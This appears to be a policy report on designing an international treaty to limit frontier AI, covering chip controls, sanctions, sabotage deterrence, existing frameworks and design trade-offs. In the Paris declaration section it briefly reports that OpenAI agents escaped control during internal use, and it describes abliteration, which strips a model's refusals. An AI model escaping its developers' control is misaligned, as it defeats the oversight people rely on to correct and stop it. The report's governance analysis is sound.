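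Benefits only partly explain why states join. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog, 2025) sorts existing research into five camps, which emphasise national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty, and domestic politics. Herzog thinks that several causes usually work together and that researchers have not yet settled which matter most. A package of benefits could therefore fail to attract a country whose army or voters object.

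### Trade and export controls

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to press states to join. Its parties could not import the listed ozone-damaging chemicals from non-parties from 1990, or export to them from 1993. A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers, and its remaining market shrank with each new party. In 1990 the parties also created a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals. China joined the protocol the following year, and India the year after that. It is hard to separate the effects of the trade ban, the fund and the arrival of cheap substitutes, but every member of the United Nations is now a party.

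MIRI proposes similar trade restrictions for AI. Parties would ban imports of AI services developed in non-party countries, partly so that firms outside the agreement couldn't undercut firms that pay for safety and monitoring. They would also deny non-parties AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The import ban would be harder to enforce than the one on refrigerants because models can be downloaded without passing through customs.

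The chip ban has a better chance, because few companies make the essential parts. Even if it only slowed a forbidden project, it would give investigators more time to find it. Suppose they have a 20% chance of finding a secret project each year. If a chip shortage stretches the project from one year to four, their chance of finding it before it finishes rises from 20% to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). MIRI adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so an isolated country's stock would gradually lose its value.

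Export controls are a much weaker penalty when a government already uses them to compete with other countries. A country that cannot buy the best chips today has little reason to fear a threat to withhold them. Lifting the existing controls would give that country a strong reason to join, but the government imposing them would have to accept the growth of a rival's industry.

### Sanctions and force

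Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to attract nearly all other states to the agreement, with economic sanctions in reserve for reluctant states. Research offers little guidance for planning such sanctions. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure* (2025) combined 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018 to examine trade links, earlier relations between the countries, and how long the sanctions lasted. It starts from the premise that almost four decades of research have produced no consensus on how these factors affect success, or even in which direction.

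MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that seek forbidden technology. Most of the world imposed crippling sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT, and other states have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. These examples are not very encouraging, because North Korea kept its weapons despite the sanctions, and an AI project might need to succeed only once.

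The bigger difficulty is penalising the United States or China. Few countries could afford to cut off either economy. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could stop supplying chipmaking machines, chips and memory respectively, but all three depend on American military protection. If the United States or China cheated, the most believable penalty would be for the other to resume racing. That would be a serious loss for a government that fears the race, but not for one that has already pulled ahead.

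The MIRI agreement would allow "protective actions" against any country moving towards superintelligence, whether or not it was a party. These would begin with sanctions and, if those failed, escalate to cyberattacks on the project and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware. Parties could consent to this in advance, but a treaty cannot create duties for a state that never accepted it. The UN Charter also permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, so bombing a non-party's data centre would be very hard to justify legally.

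### Deterrence by sabotage

States may threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to achieve dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each country would know this and hold back. The threat reduces the expected gain in the inequality, because a sabotaged project is worth little.

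*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to secretly corrupting a model and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It suggests that mutual sabotage may be the default, and that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

It is difficult for states to see enough of a rival's AI development to make MAIM work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on acting first. A country knows when it has been hit by a nuclear weapon, but to decide whether to sabotage a rival, it has to judge what is happening inside data centres it cannot enter. It might miss a dangerous project, or attack a harmless one and start the conflict it was trying to avoid.

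*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related objection that MAIM can work only if the main states already believe in it. A government that does not realise its new data centre crosses a rival's red line will not hold back, and it may see the resulting sabotage as an unprovoked attack, which could be catastrophic between nuclear powers. The paper also predicts that any such standoff would be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects easier. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

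Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whatever anyone recommends. On this view, the useful question is how to make the threats more stable. *Against racing to AGI* partly concedes the point, since an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

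Deterrence and a treaty could support each other. The 2026 article in AI Frontiers treats export controls and sabotage as a fallback if either the United States or China refuses inspections or later stops allowing them. A treaty could also make sabotage less likely by stating which projects are forbidden and requiring states to seek an explanation, and then an inspection, before they act. But a register of data centres would also be a list of targets, so governments that expect sabotage will be reluctant to fill it in truthfully.

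### When should the treaty take effect?

An entry-into-force clause can require that named major powers all ratify the treaty before it takes effect. This keeps any of them from being bound alone, but it also lets each one block the treaty by not ratifying, and the more states the clause names, the more can block it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. These are all the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The list included India, Pakistan and Israel, which had not joined the NPT, so that the recognised nuclear powers would not give up testing while those three remained free to test. India objected that the clause pressured it to accept a treaty it opposed, and never signed. The United States signed, but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000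 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, noting that the United States had never ratified. Thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, nine of the 44 ratifications are missing.

The more states that must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, the less likely it is that all of them will. If each state had a 90% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify would be 81% for two states, 59% for five and about 1% for 44. Real decisions are not independent, and one major power's refusal can persuade others to wait, as Russia's reversal suggests.

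The Kyoto Protocol instead required at least 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It could take effect without the United States, but only if Russia ratified it. An AI treaty could use shares of the world's compute in the same way, but five American companies own about 71% of that compute. A 55% threshold would therefore give the United States a veto over the treaty taking effect, and the treaty could bind the United States without China having joined.

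Naming both countries and requiring a modest number of others seems better. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan might also be essential to chip controls, but separate supply agreements could bring them in without giving each the power to block the treaty.

### Leaving and staying outside

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Withdrawal is a worse problem for an AI treaty, because a country could collect chips and expertise while it is a member and then leave with both. Under the MIRI agreement, a departing state would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and would still face protective actions if it later pursued superintelligence.

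That rule would probably work on a small country whose chips came from others. It is less likely to work on the United States, where much of the world's AI hardware is. A government that leaves because it wants to build a forbidden system has a strong reason to keep its clusters, and the remaining parties might be unable to make it give them up. If some essential component were kept under joint control from the start, or chips were replaced only in small batches, a country would lose more by leaving.

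Countries that never join can undermine the agreement too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Parties might also move forbidden research to an unmonitored country, and a few experts who emigrated could help a foreign project a great deal.

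MIRI would therefore forbid parties and their citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere. Researchers could face arrest for this work even if they had moved abroad, while those who stayed would be offered funded jobs in safer fields. The jobs may be more useful than the threat of arrest, since they would make it expensive for another country to recruit the researchers. Threatening to arrest people for work that is legal where they live would be unpopular, and many countries would refuse to extradite them.

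MIRI thinks better algorithms would take many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips. But if algorithms kept getting six times more efficient each year, a country with a hundredth of the coalition's compute could match the coalition's starting position in about two and a half years. Progress would presumably slow if the leading laboratories stopped publishing and most of their researchers obeyed the ban, and the chip controls depend heavily on that slowdown.

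### Do treaties change what states do?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 paper in *PNAS* by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, reviewed the research on this question. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, about 82 of which had enough detail for their results to be combined. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

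Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* compares the results of studies on treaties in six fields. Because the studies measured very different outcomes, such as trade flows and child labour, the paper converts each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. It reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Some treaties were associated with the opposite of what they intended. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour.

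The researchers also compared four ways of holding states to account in treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's institutions. Enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better, and measured effects were larger around the time of signing than after the treaty took legal force.

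The method has weaknesses. A Z-statistic combines the size of an effect with the precision of the measurement, so an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 counts the same as an effect of 20 with a standard error of 10. A result that is not statistically significant may also reflect too little data, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the treaties may lack rigorous studies. The published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, specified the comparisons by field and enforcement in advance, so the researchers are unlikely to have chosen them after seeing the results. But negotiators may write penalties into treaties mainly when governments already intend to comply, in which case the study would attribute to the penalties what was due to the governments' intentions.

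Other studies have the same problem, because states choose which treaties to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that a country may join because it never wanted nuclear weapons, or it may want them and give them up under pressure. Both kinds of country appear in the data as members without a bomb. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract states that were already likely to comply and still restrain them further, so evidence of the first effect does not rule out the second.

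Some treaties look more successful than the average in the review. Isaksen (2018) compared European countries' emissions under three air pollution protocols with weighted combinations of other countries that had followed similar trends before the protocols. All three protocols reduced emissions well beyond what the comparison predicted. CSIS describes a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu that matched NPT members with similar non-members. It estimated a 1.14% annual chance that a member would pursue nuclear weapons, against 6.65% for a non-member. The matching cannot fully account for ambitions that governments hide, but the NPT is a much closer precedent for AI than most of the treaties in the review.

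A newer paper, *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt, 2026), studied six organisations that carry out environmental agreements, using data from 2008 to 2018. Fine-particle pollution in the countries they served was slightly lower when the organisations performed better, at about 25.5 units at the top of the performance scale and 26.3 at the bottom. Independence in practice from member governments was one of the features most strongly associated with the improvement. This gives some support for making an AI inspectorate independent in practice, though the effect is small and reducing air pollution is a very different aim from stopping a secret training run.

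The finding about enforcement plausibly applies to AI, but it is easy to overextend, because oversight in a human rights treaty often means that a committee reads a government's report, which is very different from inspectors counting chips. Oversight alone might still fail, because if a state faces no consequences when caught, L in the inequality is zero and the state gains from cheating even when detection is almost certain. Penalties can also deter the states that most need to join, so a treaty with strong enforcement may look effective partly because reluctant states stayed out.

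Negotiators may learn more from the success of trade treaties. A country that breaks a trade agreement can lose access to particular markets, and its partners can restore that access when it complies. An AI treaty could treat access to cloud computing and chips the same way, but it could not withhold protection from an AI catastrophe, which reaches members and non-members alike. Hard bargaining may also help. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* argues that treaties negotiated amid intense disagreement, such as the world trade rules, have lasted better than those that began with easy consensus. Even so, the World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

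## Which existing agreements and laws could be extended?

Negotiators could base parts of an AI treaty on existing measures. Governments have already passed some binding rules on AI, signed several declarations about it and set up bodies to study or test it. To build on these, governments would need to work out which missing parts they could add to each, and by what legal step.

### The Council of Europe convention

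The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is already a treaty, though it isn't specific to frontier models. Its parties must ensure that AI is used in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to manage the risks, give people a way to seek a remedy when an AI system violates their rights, and report regularly to a conference of the parties. They must also consider whether to ban uses they think are incompatible with those values, but each party decides this for itself.

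These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party can apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures", so two parties might treat the same AI developer quite differently.

The convention exempts much of what a frontier AI treaty would cover. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. National defence is entirely outside its scope, and research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt. A military project could therefore train an extremely capable and dangerous model without breaching the convention.

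Nine states, including the United States under President Biden, and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the day it opened for signature in September 2024. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. China has not signed. Because it took no part in the drafting, it would need an invitation to join, and every existing party would have to consent.

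An amendment takes effect only when all the parties have accepted it, so a protocol is the more realistic way to add duties. The Council of Europe has already added two protocols to its Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose parties include the United States and Japan. A protocol on frontier models could set its own scope, leave out the exemptions and bind only the states that accept it. It would also need its own rule on who may join, because otherwise a single party could keep China out. Even then, China might not want to accept rules from a European organisation in which it has no seat.

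### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the strongest existing law on general-purpose models. It applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including those based in the US and China. All these companies must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and those whose models pose systemic risk have the heavier duties described earlier. The Act also bans a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring.

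Under the Act, the European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

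The EU AI Act does not limit how capable a model may be. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research before a product reaches the market. The European Commission also has no way to find a training run in another country if the developer never offers the model in Europe.

The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. This is much quicker than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. A new kind of duty, such as a limit on training, would need ordinary legislation.

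The EU's AI Act could spread beyond the EU in several ways. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein could adopt it through their existing agreement with the EU, under which they take on single-market laws. Other countries could copy the rules, or agree to accept the Commission's test results if the Commission accepts theirs. The EU can also join treaties itself, so an AI treaty could count compliance with the Act as meeting some of the treaty's duties. But other governments would have no vote when the EU amended the Act, so they might not want their treaty duties to depend on it.

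### Company pledges from Seoul and Hiroshima

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The original signatories included Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

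As written, this promise is stricter than what most governments have promised. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them, and no government or other body can penalise it under the commitments for getting either wrong.

The Hiroshima process began in 2023 under Japan's presidency of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. It produced a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers, including testing models, reporting on their limits and protecting their weights. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. The common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but the OECD does not inspect their models. The United States endorsed the code as a member of the G7, but China is not a member.

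At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the following year California's SB 53 required large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. A treaty could oblige every party to pass a similar law. Companies that already have a framework would have little new work to do, so they might oppose it less. The hard part would be replacing each company's own thresholds with common ones.

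### The call led by Finland and Norway

Governments have also signed two political declarations on frontier AI since September 2026. The earlier one, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is dated 21 September. Its 22 signatories were the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders and ministers, two of them Finnish, from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. (Press reports of 21 or 22 countries seem to be based on the number of names.)

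The list stayed open for other leaders. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September.

The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise. In their third point, the most relevant to a treaty, they ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

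Such an institution would do some of the jobs of a treaty body, but the signatories do not mention judging violations or updating the limits. They also do not suggest who would set the capability thresholds, and the institution would have no reason to convene anyone until those were set. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres or only publishing approved tests. The word "explore" commits the signatories to little more than discussion, with no deadline.

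To go further, the UN General Assembly could pass a resolution opening negotiations on a founding treaty. President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957, so a treaty could take several years even with American support. The 20 countries could also found the institution themselves. They include the Netherlands, which matters for chip controls, but the institution would not cover most frontier developers.

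Britain may offer another route to a treaty. Stanciuc notes that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

### The Paris declaration

President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the second declaration, on 9 November 2026. Companies as well as governments signed this one. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four research or civil society groups that day, and described the list as open. By the next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the Japanese company Sakana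 AI was no longer listed.

The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on the lists for both declarations.

Policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover misuse, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could contain testing methods, risk assessments and results.

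A common format would help governments with few experts, because they could compare two models without repeating the tests. The signatories would have to keep the test questions secret, though, either by storing them in a restricted part of the repository or by leaving them out as sensitive.

The developers' promises vary in strength. They commit to having ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", a stage that the EU AI Act mostly does not regulate and at which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. The developers' promise to support independent evaluation is weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They only acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. A developer cannot shut down copies of a model whose weights it has already published.

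Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much this requires of them depends on the country. The American companies signed though their government did not, so the standards they must meet will come mainly from the EU, individual US states and other countries where they do business.

Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. They call rapid alert systems for incidents essential, but agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

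The published texts also differ in whether they call for verification, which matters to a treaty. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the one from the French president's office, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), add verification. Canada published first, so its version may be an earlier draft. None of the versions describes how to verify that a signatory has kept its commitments.

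The French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the campaign for red lines, criticised the declaration as toothless. That seems fair regarding its legal force, since it contains no shared risk limits or penalties. Its practical value depends on whether the evaluation framework gets written. If the framework is written, governments could attach it to a treaty as a technical annex, and each party could legally require its developers to use it. A separate agreement between governments could set up the alert system sooner.

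### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN already has two AI bodies that include countries from every region. The General Assembly created both in 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

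Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make binding rules or carry out inspections. But the panel can influence what governments worry about. Aguirre recounts that in September the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. The Finnish and Norwegian call appeared the same day.

Climate diplomacy shows how a scientific panel can lead to a treaty. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. It published its first assessment in 1990, the UN General Assembly opened negotiations that December, and the framework convention was ready for signature in June 1992. The Assembly could open negotiations on AI in the same way. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States could not block the talks alone, although it could refuse to join any resulting treaty.

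The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, and the United States as seeing no need for global controls. China gives up little by taking this position while the American refusal makes such oversight unlikely. Asking whether China would admit inspectors to its own data centres would be a better test of its intentions.

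### The network of testing institutes

An international network connects some of the government institutes that test AI models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. Members have run joint tests to find out why different teams get different results from the same model, which is the kind of work needed for a common standard.

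Some countries are also cooperating in pairs. At a meeting of the French and German governments, Germany's recently established institute agreed to cooperate with its French counterpart, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent on 12 November 2026. They plan to exchange testing practices and knowledge about the risks of advanced AI, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) specifies that it creates no rights or obligations under domestic or international law.

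The institutes could do the testing for a treaty without merging into one organisation. Each party would name one institute as its official tester, and the parties would agree on the tests and accept one another's results. This resembles the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose, except that nobody yet audits the institutes. A treaty would also have to give the institutes a legal right to access models and protect the secrets they share.

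China could join the existing network or have its own testers run the same tests in parallel. Parallel testing would be easier to start, because neither side would have to hand over a model. But each government would have to trust that the other had tested the model its developers actually use.

### China's proposed organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal emphasises development, common standards and help for countries with little AI capacity. It therefore gives poorer countries a reason to join, which most Western frameworks do not.

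The AI organisation China proposed is less promising as an inspectorate. China intended it to promote cooperation and coordinate governance, not to police compute or decide when a model is too dangerous to train. Its members could add those powers through a founding treaty or a later protocol, but Western governments would probably object to an inspection body in Shanghai. It may be more realistic for the organisation to provide training and access to technology while a separate body carries out inspections.

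### American rules that a treaty could use

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some frontier models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to give it early access in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The center has the staff and company contacts that a national regulator would need under a treaty. But it tests models under agreements with developers, and no act of Congress obliges them all to take part.

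A US president could agree to share some test results with other governments without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. A permanent duty on companies to submit their models would be safer in a statute, because the next administration could drop a policy that was based only on agreements.

California's SB 53 has been binding since January 2026. Besides imposing publication and incident-reporting duties, it protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for the large companies subject to its stricter duties.

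The US Constitution forbids individual states to make treaties, so California could not join one. The federal government could cite state laws as carrying out part of a treaty, but those laws do not cover the whole country, and Congress could override them. SB 53 lets California accept suitable federal rules in place of its own requirements for reporting incidents. If legislators extended that clause to a treaty's reporting format, a company could file one report for several governments.

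### What is still missing

The table shows how each framework addresses each part of an agreement. A dash marks an empty cell, and "requested" means that the signatories want something that doesn't yet exist.

| Framework | Bans or limits | Thresholds | Verification | Information sharing | Institution | Reason to join | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe convention | Each party decides | – | – | Reports by parties | Conference of the parties | – | – |
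| EU AI Act | Some uses | Compute, or designation | Commission can test models | Incident reports | Commission's AI Office | Access to the EU market | Fines, recall of models |
| Seoul commitments | Set by each company | Set by each company | – | Published safety frameworks | – | – | – |
| Hiroshima process | – | – | – | Company reports | OECD publishes reports | – | – |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | – | Requested | Requested | Requested | Requested | Access to expertise requested | – |
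| Paris declaration | – | – | Outside evaluation, where appropriate | Repository and alerts promised | – | – | – |
| UN panel and dialogue | – | – | – | Scientific reports | Panel and meetings | A voice for every country | – |
| Network of testing institutes | – | – | – | Shared testing methods | National institutes | Technical help | – |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | – | – | – | – | Proposed | Help with AI capacity proposed | – |
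| US pre-release testing | – | – | Tests of some models | Some published results | Commerce Department centre | – | – |
| California's SB 53 | – | Compute and revenue | – | Safety frameworks and incident reports | State agencies | – | Civil penalties |

These frameworks cover information sharing best, though much of it depends on what companies choose to reveal. Only the EU and California have entries in the enforcement column, and both can penalise only companies, so no framework here provides a penalty for a government that trains a forbidden model.

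The existing entries under verification are also of limited use, because they all involve testing a model that somebody has declared. None lets one government count another's chips, inspect its data centres or check what the chips are doing. The entries under bans have a similar gap, since no government has agreed to a common limit on training or on automated AI research. Negotiators would therefore have to write from scratch the parts of a treaty that would most restrict the United States and China. So far the two countries have agreed with each other only on a channel for incidents and on broad statements about human control of weapons.

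## Which components depend on one another, and where do they conflict?

Some parts of an agreement are useless without others, so negotiators cannot choose each one separately. The table lists what each part depends on.

| Component | What it needs first | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute cap | A count of chips, and checks on their use | A party could train a forbidden model on chips that nobody has counted |
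| Falling compute cap | A body that can change the number | Better algorithms would otherwise weaken the cap every year |
| Capability red line | Access to models for testing | Chip counts and power readings do not reveal what a model can do |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Common tests, and audits of the testers | Governments would otherwise have to accept results they have no reason to believe |
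| Penalties | An agreed finding of breach | Each party would otherwise judge for itself, and the accused could dispute the facts |
| Chips as a reward for joining | A register of chips | The supplier needs to know that the chips stay where it sent them |
| Incident notices | Contact points and a list of reportable events | The sender already has the facts, so nobody has to inspect anything |
| Joint science | Very little | Scientists can work from published research |

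More parts of a treaty depend on a count of chips than on any other part. Even a capability red line needs one if the parties fear deliberate cheating, because testers can examine only the models they are shown. A government could train a dangerous model on undeclared chips and submit a harmless one. Baker and colleagues note that much of the verification work is the same whatever the rule, since inspectors must identify which models, data and code a developer used before they can run any tests on them. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if the parties track every new chip from the factory, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts.

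Some dependencies are circular. A government won't open its data centres to inspection until its rivals accept a limit, and they won't accept one until the data centres are open. A treaty can solve this by making both duties start on the same day.

### Strict limits or wide membership

Negotiators might have to choose between a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that ten states would accept and a duty to test models that a hundred would accept. Political scientists call this a choice between depth and breadth. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

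Downs and his co-authors were answering scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. They compare this to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals can still make few mistakes if it chooses easier music, and governments likewise tend to choose treaties they can easily keep.

The model has two countries with tariffs of 100%. Each punishes a violation by raising its tariffs again for a set number of periods. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment of two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. By the same logic, a pact on reporting accidents needs hardly any penalties, while a cap on training needs severe ones that fewer states will accept.

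*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three researchers, explains why many organisations start small and add members later, an approach one could call "deep, then broad". Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states that vote on a single policy. Suppose the policy were a compute cap, and the states' preferred caps ran from 1 × 10²⁴ to 11 × 10²⁴ FLOP in equal steps. A majority vote would settle on the middle preference, 6 × 10²⁴. If only the five strictest states voted, they would settle on 3 × 10²⁴, and could admit other states once those states were ready to accept that cap.

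Gilligan objects that the trade-off exists only if every member must adopt the same policy. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols allow different limits for different countries, so adding a reluctant state need not loosen anyone else's limit, and excluding it only loses the cuts it would have made. The Montreal Protocol took effect with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of CFCs, a group of ozone-destroying chemicals.

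This solution works less well for a cap on training. Any reduction in pollution helps, so even a weak target for one country is an improvement. But a single dangerous model could harm everyone, and a higher cap for one country is what its rivals fear. Starting with the most willing states doesn't work either, because a cap needs the United States and China from the beginning. The parties could instead keep the same cap for every country and vary the other duties. A country with no cluster above 1,000 H100s might only file a yearly declaration, and a poor country might pay nothing towards inspections.

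Schmalensee, in *Greenhouse Policy Architectures and Institutions*, recommended building durable institutions for climate policy before choosing strict targets. Harvard's Belfer Center describes this "broad, then deep" approach as starting with wide agreements that require only cheap measures. Schmalensee's argument depended on having decades to act, during which any target would come to look too strong or too weak. An AI agreement may not have time to start with cheap measures and add stricter ones later.

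A broad agreement can also stay shallow. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out that the Paris climate agreement relies on political pressure, so states can promise too little without facing consequences. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines whether the world trade system, which decides by consensus, became less effective as it gained members. A broad AI agreement meant to become stricter would therefore have to start with a voting rule other than consensus.

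### Precise rules or lasting rules

A treaty could forbid training above 10²⁵ FLOP, or it could forbid training any model that can automate AI research. Inspectors can check whether a training run exceeds the compute limit, but the limit will soon be out of date. A ban based on capability might still make sense in ten years, but the parties would argue about which models it covers.

Finke finds the same conflict in the conditions for relaxing a limit, since the conditions that best reflect the danger are usually the hardest to verify. Finke would put accuracy ahead of ease of verification, assuming governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If governments are less afraid, they will probably care more about whether they can verify the condition.

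The LessWrong post *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* calls it premature to worry about exact rules, because countries with clear and largely shared goals end up with strong treaties. That is a fair reason to start talking, but shared goals don't always lead to agreement on verification. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had all agreed to ban those weapons, but six and a half years of talks on how to check the ban failed in 2001.

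The treaty could contain both kinds of rule, with the lasting description in the main text and the current number in an annex. The parties would presume that a model trained below the number was legal unless tests showed that it had the forbidden ability. Developers would dislike the uncertainty, since they could stay below the number and still have to stop. It would be unfair to penalise them for training they had begun in good faith, but the treaty could still require them to secure the model.

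### Speed or legitimacy

Suppose the technical body learns that a laboratory in Brazil may be close to a forbidden capability, but it cannot publish the evidence. It could order the laboratory to stop immediately, or ask a hundred governments to vote first.

How fast the parties must act depends on how quickly a country that cheats could catch up or pull ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in development by a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day, it would need twelve months to catch up. If it waited two years to resume, it would need less than six, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A procedure that takes a year, like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, would barely be fast enough at the start and much too slow later.

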